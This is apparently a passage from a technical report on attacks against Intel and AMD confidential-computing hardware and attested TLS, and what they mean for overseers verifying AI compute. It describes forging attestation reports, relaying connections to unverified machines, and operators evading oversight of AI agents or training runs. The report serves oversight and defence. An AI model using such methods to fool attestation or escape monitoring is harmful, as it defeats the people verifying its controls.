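Chuang and colleagues then tried the stolen Intel key on systems that relied on TDX. BuilderNet assembles users' transactions into blocks for the Ethereum blockchain and processes millions of dollars in value each month. It uses TDX to stop its operators from exploiting what they see. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. They tested a non-production instance, so they did not interfere with anyone's transactions.

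The researchers next attacked dstack, Phala Network's tools for running ordinary software in TDX, and undermined attestation for an AI system. NVIDIA's GPU protection depends on a confidential VM on the main processor, and a forged TDX report let them pretend to have one. They then presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own.

In the demonstration, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and an interface to a large language model both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. The GPU report was genuine, but it described a GPU in another machine. Someone who typed a confidential question into the language model would have seen a successful check, even though the operator could read everything.

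The researchers also broke Secret Network, the private blockchain whose master key an SGX flaw had exposed in 2022. They recorded the memory traffic of a Secret Network enclave, recovered that node's private key, and used it to obtain the network's current master key. They could have forged an attestation report to join the network. They chose this route to show that protecting Intel's attestation enclaves alone would not be enough, because any enclave that holds a valuable secret can leak it in the same way.

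### DDRop and updates that never reach memory

TEE.fail could read memory traffic but not change it. Battering RAM could change it, but its method did not work on DDR5, because the newer memory receives its commands in a different format. On 14 September 2026, researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google published DDRop. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that it is the first active interposer attack on DDR5.

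DDRop blocks selected writes to memory, so a block keeps its old contents after the processor tries to update it. Without a freshness check, the processor accepts those contents the next time it reads the block, so the attacker doesn't need to decrypt anything. The attack works on TDX, SEV-SNP, and the server version of SGX, and does not depend on a bug in the victim's software.

The attacker has to control the host's software and visit the server once. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports that installing the interposer takes minutes and that software can carry out the rest of the attack. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and forced the memory to run slowly, which an alert customer might have noticed. The DDRop interposer is compact and runs at the memory's normal speed.

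The most serious results concern TDX. The researchers suppressed updates that Intel's trusted TDX module made to its memory records, which gave them access to memory that belonged to other VMs. They read a victim's private data and switched its VM into debug mode, then restored the original settings so that the VM kept running with its attestation status unchanged.

The researchers demonstrated those two results only in TDX's default mode. The stronger mode would prevent tampering between VMs with different keys, but it does not stop attackers from tampering with their own VM. The researchers started a VM with code they chose and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a trusted program. Intel's module then issued a valid report containing the false measurement. This attack works in both modes.

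The forged measurement is the more worrying result for someone overseeing an AI operator, because the operator runs the suspect VM and doesn't need to attack anyone else's. The harm is more contained than with TEE.fail, though, because DDRop did not extract an attestation key. The forged reports have to come from a machine with an interposer in it. That machine can't keep forging them once an inspector finds and removes the device, whereas a stolen key works until verifiers reject it.

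De Meulemeester and colleagues report that DDRop can interfere with protected VMs on AMD's chips, but they claim forged attestation only for Intel's TDX. Battering RAM had already forged SEV-SNP attestation on older AMD servers, so a verifier has little reason to treat newer ones as safe from an operator with an interposer.

### The cost of an attack

Chuang and colleagues compare their budget of less than $1,000 with an estimate of about $170,000 from a 2020 study of attacks on enclave memory. With physical attacks thought to cost that much, projects that relied on TEEs often acknowledged them but dismissed them as work for well-equipped laboratories.

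| Attack | Equipment | Data exposed | Data altered | Attestation forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Under $10 | Yes, through a back door | Yes | Yes, on SEV-SNP |
| Battering RAM | Under $50 | Yes, on SGX | Yes | Yes, on SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | Yes | No | Yes, with a stolen SGX key |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Yes | No | Yes, with a stolen Intel key |
| DDRop | $159 in parts | Yes, on TDX | Yes | Yes, on TDX |

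The figures cover different kinds of equipment. WireTap and TEE.fail needed instruments that could record fast memory traffic, while DDRop only has to block some of it. The $159 is the cost per device when building ten, excluding labour and development. None of the totals includes a practice server or the time of someone who understands memory hardware, and the expertise needed for these attacks is still rare.

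But the researchers have already developed the attacks, and the DDRop team has published its designs. The remaining costs are trivial compared with the price of a server with AI chips. An overseer can no longer assume that the attack is too expensive for an operator who could afford the server.

### Why AMD repaired BadRAM but not the interposer attacks

The vendors' responses changed sharply after BadRAM:

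| Attack | Intel | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Software fix | Firmware fix |
| Battering RAM | Out of scope | Out of scope, no mitigation planned |
| WireTap | Out of scope, no patch planned | Not a target of the attack |
| TEE.fail | Out of scope | Out of scope, no mitigation planned |

In a reply to WireTap quoted in eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, Intel acknowledged that its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection" against attackers with physical capabilities. It kept to this position after TEE.fail. AMD responded to Battering RAM and TEE.fail by referring readers to the threat model in its SEV-SNP white paper.

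DDRop's authors also told both companies before publication. The attack falls within exclusions that both companies had already published.

The scope of AMD's threat model explains part of the difference between BadRAM and the other attacks. AMD designed SEV-SNP to resist a hostile host, and such a host could carry out BadRAM through software on a server with unlocked memory modules, so AMD could hardly have dismissed the whole attack as physical. An interposer, however, always requires physical access to the hardware, either at the server or before delivery.

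But scope can't be the whole explanation, because AMD also issued firmware against the physical attack on its security processor that Shen reported. Firmware could address both that attack and BadRAM. The interposer attacks, however, exploit the encryption itself, which is part of the processor's circuitry. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not use microcode to change the encryption on existing chips.

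Neither vendor has a simple remedy for servers already in use, and this practical obstacle is probably at least as important as the threat model that puts these attacks out of scope. The distinction matters to a verifier because "out of scope" might suggest that the vendor could remove the risk if enough customers asked. No future security version will distinguish machines that resist interposers from machines that don't, so the certification gap for these attacks will last as long as the hardware.

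New processors could stop these attacks, but only if they protect memory differently. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel plans to replace SGX with TDX. That change alone would not help, because TEE.fail and DDRop both work on TDX. Chuang and colleagues call for more research into encryption that doesn't produce repeated ciphertext and can still cover a large memory. To stop DDRop, designers would also have to restore freshness, and so find a substitute with less overhead than the tree that Intel abandoned.

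### Whether the physical exclusion is reasonable

The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks is defensible. They published it years before these attacks, and no processor can be expected to resist everyone who can take it apart. Large cloud companies guard their data centres, and a dishonest technician would have to find the right server, fit the device unnoticed, and control the host's software. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. The interposer attacks change little for a company that mainly fears other tenants or remote intruders.

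The researchers reply that customers bought the technology to avoid trusting the cloud provider, and the provider has physical access to the servers. De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) summarise the sales pitch in their *BadRAM* slides as "TEEs lock out the cloud provider". *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an article from October 2025, describes "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" among companies that use TEEs. Guards also don't help if the company that employs them is the adversary, or if a government orders it to cooperate. The DDRop team lists such orders, dishonest staff and tampering during delivery among the ways an attacker could gain access.

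The lack of known attacks is only weak evidence of safety, because most victims would see no sign of one. Still, few people have probably tried, since an attacker who wants a company's data can usually find an easier way in than through the memory of a guarded server.

An ordinary customer of a large cloud company knows roughly where its data are and who employs the guards, but a verifier who receives an attestation report over the internet may know neither. A forger could have signed the report with a key taken from a server in a garage, in which case the security of professional data centres would offer no protection.

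Vendors designed server TEEs for data centres where the operator provides physical security. Chuang and colleagues find that many blockchain projects instead use them in networks that anyone can join from anywhere, because the hardware is supposed to replace trust in the operator. Inspecting AI chips would present a similar problem, since their owner controls the building as well as the machine.

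The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks is therefore defensible as an account of what the chips can do, but attestation cannot show a remote verifier that nobody with access to the server has attacked it. If the operator has a reason to cheat and the verifier doesn't know who can open the server, a valid report from a current Intel chip is not much better evidence than the operator's own word. AMD's record on current servers is somewhat better, because neither TEE.fail nor DDRop demonstrated forged SEV-SNP reports, but AMD does not promise to resist physical attacks either.

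Since TEE.fail, several blockchain projects have begun to check where the hardware is. Some ask for evidence that a machine belongs to a known cloud company. A stricter method accepts only individual processors listed as being in secure places, so a key stolen from any other processor is useless. Both methods require someone trustworthy to vouch for the building and the people in it. They would also miss an interposer planted before the server arrived.

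## Attested connections that end at the wrong machine

Accepting only processors in known places helps only if the user's data go to one of them. In 2026, Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and his co-authors showed that a client can receive a genuine attestation report from a trustworthy machine while its encrypted connection ends at a different one. The flaw is in the protocol that links the report to the connection, so it affects servers with either Intel or AMD chips.

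### What ties a report to a connection

Most programs encrypt their internet traffic with TLS, the protocol that protects web pages. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the client and the server exchange public values and each computes the same shared secret from them. They use this secret to encrypt the rest of the handshake. The server then presents a certificate containing its name and proves with a signature that the certificate is its own. Finally, both sides derive the keys that will encrypt the actual data.

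A TLS certificate identifies the server but doesn't show what software the server runs. Attested TLS adds an attestation report to provide that information. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that a valid identity and a valid report are not enough if they belong to different endpoints.

The usual checks on a report's signature, measurement and security version don't show which connection the report was made for. To bind the report to a connection, the server has to put a value unique to that connection in the report's free field, and the client has to compute the value independently and check that the two match. If the value depends on a secret that only the two ends share, a report made for another connection will not match.

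Cocos AI, a platform for joint computing on several parties' private data, did not tie its attestation report to the connection's shared secret. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina explain in *TLS and TEEs* that the client sends a random number and the confidential VM creates a new public and private key. The report contains a single fingerprint of the public key and the number, so the client knows that the report is fresh and that a genuine TEE attested the public key. But because the fingerprint doesn't depend on the shared secret, anyone else who has the private key can complete the handshake and pass every check.

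### Diversion and relay

Sardar's research covers two separate failures, diversion and relay. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, examined Intel's version of attested TLS and a proposed standard, both of which send the report in place of the usual certificate. The client learns what code the server runs but loses the proof of the server's name. The measurement doesn't include the name either, so an attacker can divert the connection to a different data centre, as Usama and Peg (2026) explained in a conference talk. In a February 2025 email, Sardar wrote that this failure occurs even if every attestation mechanism works perfectly.

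A diverted client may still reach a genuine TEE running the approved code, but the attacker chooses which one and could choose a server on their own premises with an interposer in it.

In a relay attack, the report comes from one machine and the connection ends at another, which need not have a TEE. Sardar studied these attacks with Viacheslav Dubeyko of IBM and Jean-Marie Jacquet of the University of Namur. They used ProVerif, a program that takes descriptions of a protocol and an attacker's powers, then searches for a sequence of messages that breaks a stated rule.

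Their rule can be put in one line. Suppose a client accepts a report on a connection with secret *x*, and the server issued that report on a connection with secret *y*. The report is bound to the connection only if *x* = *y* in every possible case. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, applied the rule to three secrets, which give three levels of binding:

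| Level | Secret | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shared secret from the start of the handshake | Nothing directly, but the later keys come from it |
| 2 | The client's handshake key | The client's last handshake message |
| 3 | The client's application key | The data the client sends |

Level 3 implies level 2, which implies level 1. Only level 3 covers the key that encrypts a user's prompt or password.

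### Seven ways to bind a report

The researchers tested seven choices of what to put in the report. All are for attestation during the handshake. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, list the known users of each, and Sardar and colleagues give the results in an earlier version of the same document:

| Contents of the report | Known users | Highest level reached |
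|---|---|---|
| 1. The client's random number from TLS | Meta's original design | None |
| 2. A separate random number for attestation | None | None |
| 3. An "early exporter", computed from the client's opening message | None | 1 |
| 4. The server's public key | None | None |
| 5. Items 2 and 3 | None | 1 |
| 6. Items 2 and 4 | Contrast, Cocos AI, an industry prototype, Meta's revised design | None |
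| 7. Items 2, 3 and 4 | A proposed standard, since withdrawn | 1 |

Meta's design is for Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp in confidential VMs. Contrast, a product of Edgeless Systems, runs customers' software in confidential VMs.

None of the seven methods prevented relay attacks. The researchers' proposal for the handshake reached level 2. They think level 3 may be impossible during the handshake without further assumptions, because the server has to produce its report before the client has authenticated the server.

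### What the attacker must already control

The attacker has to intercept the connection between the client and the server. A malicious host can do this easily for its own servers.

The attacker's other requirements depend on the method. In the researchers' outline, an attack on the first method needs no stolen key, because the attacker forwards the client's random number to a genuine machine and returns that machine's report to the client. If the report contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key, which should never leave the TEE.

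NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the US government vulnerability database's entry for the flaw, lists physical access, a side channel and a speculative attack on the processor as ways an attacker could extract this key. The TEE.fail attack had already extracted signing keys from a cryptographic library inside a confidential VM, so it is realistic to assume that an operator with an interposer could extract this one.

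The key can also leak without an attack on the hardware. An operator might supply it to the VM from outside and keep a copy, or a bug in the VM's software might expose it. Sardar and colleagues add poor randomness as a possible cause. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while signalling success, although nobody has shown that this exposed a key in attested TLS. The attestation report would not reveal any of these problems, because the hardware signs whatever value the software supplies without checking how the key was generated or who else has it.

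### How serious the flaw is

Miladinovic and colleagues, who work on Cocos AI, accept the analysis. They maintain that their protocol is secure if the private key stays in the TEE, and that breaking the TEE's isolation is "a non-trivial feat" on current, properly configured hardware. They also concede that a sound design should not depend on a single assumption. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) makes a similar argument for Anjuna, a company that sells a competing design. Van Lare says the flaw is real, but that it lies in one way of joining attestation to a connection and does not break the hardware.

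Sardar and colleagues consider attested TLS "one of the weakest links in the ecosystem". They point out that the flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, the same as Heartbleed, a notorious bug in TLS software, and higher than Fabricked's 5.9.

The severity scores are poor evidence for this. WireTap and TEE.fail have no scores, and AMD's score for Fabricked left out the harm to confidentiality. Heartbleed let anyone on the internet read parts of a vulnerable server's memory, while OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the new flaw as needing local access and a complex attack.

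The makers' defence is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud provider and fears outsiders. It is weaker against a hostile host, who may be able to extract the key and already controls the network around the server. It also does not cover Meta's original design, in which the attacker needed no key.

### The makers' responses

The researchers first reported the flaw on 7 October 2025, and the makers of Cocos AI published their account 143 days later, on 27 February 2026. The flaw received the catalogue number CVE-2026-33697 on 26 March. News reports often linked that number to other products. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), for example, mentions it together with Private Processing and Contrast. The official entry lists only Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, though Sardar and colleagues argue that the same weakness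 affects the other products.

| System | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the flaw and published a repair plan, but had no patch on 26 March |
| Industry prototype | The Confidential Computing Consortium's project archived it on 22 July |
| Contrast | Edgeless Systems published an advisory on 29 July and a more severe one on 24 August |
| Privasys | Moved two software libraries to attestation after the handshake on 4 September |
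| Private Processing | Meta changed its specification from method 1 to method 6 |

In September, Sardar and colleagues judged Contrast and Meta's system still vulnerable. Their list of public acknowledgements includes Edgeless Systems and Privasys but not Meta. Meta's change is an improvement even though method 6 also fails the formal test, because an attacker would at least need to obtain a private key.

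According to OffSeq's threat database (2026), versions of Contrast before 1.16.0 accepted a valid report with the expected software and patches from any machine (CVE-2026-100835). An attacker could impersonate a Contrast service if they could intercept the traffic and could forge reports or extract secrets from a single TEE machine in their possession. The interposer attacks make the forgery or extraction easier. A verifier could accept only listed chips, but participants in the standards work have asked how it would obtain a trustworthy list.

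### The work on a repaired standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the TLS standards, has a working group called SEAT on the problem. The group has two competing proposals.

One proposed solution postpones attestation until the handshake is over. The client then asks for a report containing a value that both sides derive from the finished connection (Sardar, 2026, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation and Proposed Solution in Post-handshake Attestation*). An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the genuine server, which produce different values, so a relayed report fails the comparison. Sardar and colleagues believe that this reaches level 3.

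The other proposal keeps a report in the handshake. In *Early Attestation at SEAT, IETF-125*, Sheffer, Fossati and colleagues changed how it binds the report to fit the charter of the IETF's SEAT working group. According to the group's chairs, the charter allows extensions to TLS but no changes to its existing messages or to the way it derives keys. Sheffer asked the group to adopt the draft in March, but Sardar still thought it was outside the charter, according to the minutes of the *SEAT Working Group meeting*.

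Sardar and colleagues have since reported that the revised proposal is still open to relay, because its binding value doesn't come from a shared secret. The proposal now also includes attestation after the handshake. They accept that this may prevent relay, but see no reason to keep the earlier step as well. Sardar has an interest in this dispute as a co-author of the rival proposal, but other participants have reproduced the relay results, and the older proposed standard was withdrawn by its authors in July.

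If attestation happens later, a careless application could send private data before the check is complete. Paul Wouters raised this risk at a meeting recorded in the IETF's *SEAT* minutes and doubted that formal analysis would cover it. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services* proposes a system called TLSLatch, which addresses this by holding back outgoing traffic until verification succeeds. It does not require changes to the application or its TLS software.

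The IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* lists the SEAT group's documents, with entries up to 20 September 2026. It shows that the group had adopted only one, on security goals and use cases. Both repair proposals were still individual drafts, so an overseer who needed attested connections had to choose a design without an agreed standard.

### What the proofs leave out

Formal analysis found the relay attack on Meta's system. The security firm Trail of Bits had missed it in an extensive review that used no formal methods.

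But a proof covers only the rule and the attacker specified in it. Sardar's earlier formal study found diversion but missed relay because it tested different properties. The relay study started with a version of the protocol that already prevented diversion, and relay still succeeded. The relay study's results have also changed. Miladinovic and colleagues report an early finding that all the methods failed even level 1, but three reach it in the August table. Level 1 still leaves the user's data exposed, so the change doesn't make any of the methods safe.

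The relay study also models only connections in which just the server authenticates itself. NVD suggests that Cocos AI users reduce their risk by having both sides authenticate with certificates from an outside authority, but the study can't show how much this helps. Sardar's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, an abstract for an April talk, described the formal analysis of attestation after the handshake as still under way.

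### Repair without new chips

An interposer attack exploits encryption built into the processor, but developers can repair a connection protocol with a software update, as Privasys did. The client's software has to change too, so a verifier can refuse to send anything to a server that doesn't support the safer protocol, without waiting for Intel or AMD. The repair doesn't stop an operator with a stolen attestation key from forging a report that contains the correct value for their own connection. Even a perfect binding would then connect the client securely to the wrong machine.

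The protocol would still need repair even with better hardware, because an operator could keep one compliant server to produce true reports and send users to another where it had removed an AI agent's runtime limits. Sardar and colleagues wrote in August that attestation during the handshake does AI agents more harm than good. In September they replaced this with a more careful position, that successful attestation is one input into governance but not enough evidence that an agent remains under effective control.

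The binding also protects only the parties to the connection. If an operator sends a regulator a file of attestation reports every month, the reports may show that some machine ran the approved code, but not that any user's request reached it.

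## How long the flaws went undiscovered and how vendors responded

A regulator's old attestation reports can lose value years after the chips signed them, because a report shows only that a machine had the fixes known at the time. How much value they lose depends on how long serious flaws stay hidden. Two more cases from 2023, Downfall on Intel's chips and CacheWarp on AMD's, help show how long that is.

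### Downfall and CacheWarp

Downfall, like Foreshadow, leaks data through speculative execution. When Intel processors speculatively ran an instruction that gathers scattered data from memory, they exposed the contents of internal registers. Moghimi (2023) explains in *Downfall* that one customer of a cloud server could use this to steal another's passwords and encryption keys if both shared a processor core. The flaw also leaked data from SGX, Intel's enclave technology.

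Moghimi reported Downfall to Intel on 24 August 2022, and the flaw became public 349 days later, on 8 August 2023. Intel already knew about it in November 2022, when Secret Network was readmitting machines after ÆPIC Leak. Moghimi dates the first affected processors to 2014, but Tom's Hardware dates them to 2015, the year Intel launched Skylake, the first affected generation. Counting from 2015, Downfall went undiscovered for seven years.

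According to Anjuna, attestation could identify patched processors from 22 August 2023, and Intel planned to enforce the patch from 19 September. The certification gap was therefore 14 days for a verifier that required the patch as soon as attestation could identify it, and 42 days for one that waited for Intel to enforce it. Intel estimated that the patch could slow some workloads by up to 50%, so honest operators had a reason to delay installing it, and dishonest operators could claim the same reason.

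CacheWarp affected SEV-SNP, AMD's confidential VM technology. AMD says that a malicious hypervisor could interfere with how the processor writes cached data back to memory. A VM could then lose its latest changes and keep using old values. DDRop later had a similar effect but required a device inside the server, while CacheWarp needed only software.

Dark Reading's *'CacheWarp' AMD VM Bug Opens the Door to Privilege Escalation* reports that the researchers contacted AMD in late April 2023. AMD released a patch for third-generation EPYC processors on 14 November, the day the flaw became public. It released none for the first two generations, because their earlier versions of SEV were not designed to protect the integrity of a VM's memory.

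### The cases compared

The undiscovered periods below are rounded to whole years. They start from the first sale of processors with Intel's SGX (2015) and TDX (2023) or AMD's SEV-SNP (2021), and of Intel's Ice Lake (2019) and AMD's Zen (2017) processors. "Up to" marks an upper limit where the report date or the range of affected chips is uncertain. A dash marks a missing date or an unclear result. "Host" means the attacker must control the host's software.

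| Attack | Undiscovered period | Report to publication | Fix, relative to publication | Certification gap | Access needed | Attestation forgeable | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | 2 years | 7 months | Before | – | Any software | Yes | Fixed |
| ÆPIC Leak (2022) | 2 years | 247 days | Same day | At least 112 days | Host | Yes | Fixed |
| Downfall (2023) | 7 years | 349 days | Same day | 14 days | Any software | – | Fixed |
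| CacheWarp (2023) | 2 years | About 200 days | Same day | – | Host | Not shown | Fixed for SEV-SNP |
| BadRAM (2024) | Up to 4 years | – | – | – | Host, sometimes physical | Yes | Fixed |
| EntrySign (2025) | 7 years | 131 days | 48 days before | – | Host | – | Fixed |
| RMPocalypse (2025) | 4 years | 252 days | By publication | – | Host | Yes | Fixed |
| Interposer attacks (2025–26) | None | – | No fix | Open | Physical | Yes | Out of scope |
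| Fabricked (2026) | Up to 4 years | 254 days | 120 to 139 days before | None | Host | Yes | Fixed |
| TDXRay (2026) | Up to 3 years | – | No fix | Open | Host | No | Left to developers |
| Milan root key (2026) | 5 years | About 1 month | No fix | Open | Host | Yes | No action |
| Skyfall (2026) | Up to 5 years | – | Partly 3 months before | – | Host | Not shown | Fixed |
| Mior (2026) | Up to 5 years | – | Partly 3 months before | – | Host | Yes | Fixed |

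The weaknesses behind the interposer attacks were known from the start, because Intel described them in 2021 as it brought the simpler memory encryption to its servers. Buyers learned in 2025 how little it cost to exploit them.

Intel's certification gap has shrunk for verifiers who act quickly, from at least 112 days in 2022 to 14 in 2023, and in its last three rounds of repairs Intel released the new verification data on the day of disclosure. But the gap has grown for verifiers who keep the default setting, from 42 days for Downfall to a year in each of those three rounds.

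The wait between a flaw's report and its publication gets less attention, though it was longer than the known certification gap in every case that the vendor fixed. AMD completely closed the certification gap for Fabricked, but by then verifiers had accepted vulnerable machines for 254 days after AMD learned of the flaw. Secrecy during this time is reasonable, since publishing a flaw before the fix would expose everybody. But even a verifier who follows every notice on the day it appears is months behind the vendor.

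### What the periods can show

The eight flaws with a dated report to the vendor went undiscovered for a median of about four years. That figure is rough. For example, if Fabricked affected only Zen 5 servers, which went on sale in late 2024, it went undiscovered for less than one year instead of four.

AMD's first processor with SEV-SNP, Milan, already had the flaws behind CacheWarp, EntrySign, RMPocalypse and the theft of the root key when it went on sale in 2021. It also had StackWarp, which CISPA lists as affecting confidential VMs on every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5. A fully updated Milan server could produce a valid attestation report that year while containing at least five serious flaws that nobody is known to have reported by then.

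These figures cover only flaws that someone found and published. They also over-represent older products, because nobody can yet find a seven-year-old flaw in TDX, which Intel has sold only since 2023. Finding few old flaws in a new product is therefore weak evidence of a better design. Differences between vendors are just as hard to interpret, because researchers find more flaws where they have documentation and source code.

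The dates also cover only discoveries reported to the vendor, and the published cases give no way to estimate how often someone else had found a flaw earlier and kept it secret.

An overseer should nevertheless assume that today's fully updated machines have serious flaws that will become public in the next few years. A particular operator may not know of any, because finding one has usually taken specialists months. A company that wants to evade a spending cap may have easier methods, but a state that wants to hide a large training run could afford to hire the specialists.

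### Whether anyone has used the flaws

No theft or fraud is known to have been traced to a break of SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP. Kisand and Randmets wrote in 2025 that automated tools for exploiting SGX vulnerabilities were "already out there in the wild", but that doesn't show that anyone has used them against a victim. Swidowski and colleagues found no evidence among Google's own confidential VM customers that anyone had exploited the five TDX flaws from their review.

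This is reassuring only if an attack would have left a trace and somebody was looking for it. Leaks through the processor leave very little trace. Moghimi says that Downfall looks mostly like an ordinary program and that off-the-shelf antivirus software cannot detect it. A detector could in theory watch the processor's performance counters for unusual activity, but it would have to run on the host, which may itself be compromised. When the attacker owns the machine, as in the Secret Network case, nobody else can see signs of an attack.

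Physical attacks leave more evidence while the interposer is in place, since an inspector could find it. Once the attacker has stolen a key and removed the interposer, there may be nothing left to find.

Overseers have a better chance of detecting forged reports. If a thief uses one stolen key to impersonate many machines, reports that appear to come from the same chip may turn up in places where a single chip could not be. To notice this, overseers would have to compare the reports that different verifiers receive, for example by pooling them in a shared log. A thief who used each key in only one place would still escape notice.

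Cloud providers are best placed to look for attacks, but a customer who bought a confidential VM to avoid relying on Google's word gains little from Google's statement.

Perhaps the best indirect evidence comes from blockchains, where someone who breaks a TEE can profit immediately. A dishonest BuilderNet operator, for example, could have used a forged report to trade ahead of users. No such case is known, which suggests that criminals have mostly chosen other targets, although profits made this way would be hard to distinguish from skilful trading. Unlike a thief, an AI company or state evading oversight would want to go unnoticed for years. It would also already own the machines. The lack of known crime is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave.

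### What each response leaves a verifier able to do

Vendors have responded to reported flaws in four ways, and these matter more to a verifier than the severity scores do.

| Response | Examples | What the verifier can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed with a new security version | ÆPIC Leak, Fabricked | Refuse machines below that version |
| Left to software developers | TDXRay | Approve only software whose developers have dealt with the leak, and check for its measurement |
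| Declared out of scope | TEE.fail, DDRop | Find out who can open the server |
| Judged to need no action | Milan root key | Refuse the processor model, or accept the risk |

Even a proper fix may require more than new firmware. AMD's *IOMMU Write Buffer Vulnerability* lists the minimum firmware version that verifiers should require from Milan servers. Owners could reach that version by installing security processor firmware released in July 2025 or a full platform update released that September. Both options also require an operating system update, so a verifier who checks only the firmware version may confirm only part of the fix.

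The verifier's software can fail too. In August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed a flaw that could make the library that checks TDX attestation reports return too little detail about a platform's security. Intel had earlier warned that the library's list of advisories affecting a machine might be incomplete, although its report of whether the machine was up to date was still correct. That earlier error did not affect verifiers that required up-to-date machines, but a verifier that allowed outdated machines as long as certain flaws were absent from the list could have accepted a machine it was meant to reject.

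The boundary between the second and third responses is blurred. TDXRay demonstrated its techniques on Intel's chips. When AMD learned of them, it called them known and out of scope, and advised developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. Intel gave much the same advice. A verifier can more usefully classify the flaws by whether better software would help. It would help against TDXRay, though with considerable drawbacks, but developers can do much less about an interposer.

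A vendor may repair a flaw even though it promised no protection against that kind of attack, as AMD did with the physical attack that Shen reported. AMD lists the repaired versions along with a flag in the platform information that verifiers can check.

The fourth response is the worst for a verifier because it gives no warning, as happened with Milan's root key. A vendor that declares an attack out of scope at least tells customers where its protection ends.

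### What independent reviews found

Some vendors let outsiders examine their designs privately, which can catch flaws before attackers do. Google spent nine months reviewing the first version of TDX and reported the results in 2023. Working with Intel's engineers, the reviewers identified 81 possible lines of attack and confirmed 10 security issues. They had no machine that could run TDX, so they relied on source code and documents.

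Microsoft and Intel then reviewed version 1.5 and found several more vulnerabilities. In 2025 Google examined the same version, this time with a working machine, and found the flaw that gave a hypervisor complete control of a protected VM. Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature* reports that Google's review produced five vulnerabilities and a further 35 weaknesses and suggested improvements. Two competent teams had already reviewed TDX, so a clean report from any one team would have been misleading.

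Reviews also have limits that a summary can leave out. Swidowski and colleagues did not examine attacks that rely on a VM's memory access patterns, such as TDXRay. They could not examine MCHECK, Intel's code for checking that a platform is configured correctly, because Intel did not supply the source. Intel lists several MCHECK flaws that it fixed in May and August 2025. The review also excluded the Migration Trust Domain, which the team did not consider ready. This helper VM decides whether another server is trustworthy before a protected VM moves there, and passes on the key that encrypts the transfer.

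On 10 November 2026, a flaw in that helper became public. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-44685* (2026) describes it as a way to bypass authentication by spoofing and rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Kovacs's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026) reports that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities that week, some still without a fix, and that the critical ones included flaws in TDX software. Intel (2026) had issued another high-severity advisory for the main TDX module in August, six months after Google published its review.

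The reviews were still worth doing, because Intel repaired serious flaws that might otherwise have remained for years. But the vendor has to act on the findings. Google's 2022 review described how someone could turn on debugging in a VM's management page, and AMD did not give that page separate protection afterward.

An overseer could reasonably require an independent review before accepting a TEE, and should read the review's exclusions as carefully as its findings. A review that excludes physical attacks, memory access patterns and unavailable source code omits much of what a hostile operator would try to exploit.

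### Flaws found with AI

In its 2025 review, Google also tested whether its Gemini models could find flaws in a TEE. The team gave Gemini the code and specification for each of 97 functions in the TDX module and asked it to find places where speculative execution might read data it shouldn't. The search took five hours and produced about 200 reports, almost half of them duplicates. After three days of sorting, the reviewers had 16 plausible cases. Intel had already protected nine of them, two would matter only on different hardware, and five were new. Intel acknowledged that the five new cases affected security and assigned three vulnerability numbers to them.

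Later models have found far more. In *MJOLNIR*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to examine roots of trust, the components that hold a device's secrets, check its start-up code and sign its measurements, in three open-source projects. One was Caliptra, which chipmakers build into data-centre processors. Some agents looked for flaws using each project's threat model, others tried to refute the findings, and another wrote tests to reproduce those that were not refuted. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security-relevant bugs.

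Some of the 64 flaws are missing safeguards, whose absence would help an attacker only in combination with another capability, such as a physical attack. The system also misses many flaws. When MacDonald and colleagues tested it on 34 known flaws in Caliptra that its developers had fixed after the models' training ended, it found 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. In five scans with the weaker model, 16 of 25 issues appeared in only one, so more scans would probably find more.

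AI will probably shorten the time that flaws go undiscovered, particularly where the code is public, and verifiers should expect to raise their minimum versions more often. This helps vendors who search their own code before selling a chip. It also puts processors already in use at risk, because an operator can run the same kind of search without reporting the results. MacDonald and colleagues point out that a manufacturer can't correct flaws in a chip's circuits or permanent start-up code after making it. An agreement that relies on the same AI servers for several years would have to allow for the discovery of flaws that no update can fix.

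### Whether two vendors are safer than one

An overseer might try to reduce the risk by requiring hardware from both Intel and AMD. The practical obstacles are modest in the cloud, since *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (Li, 2025) notes that Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud offer both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

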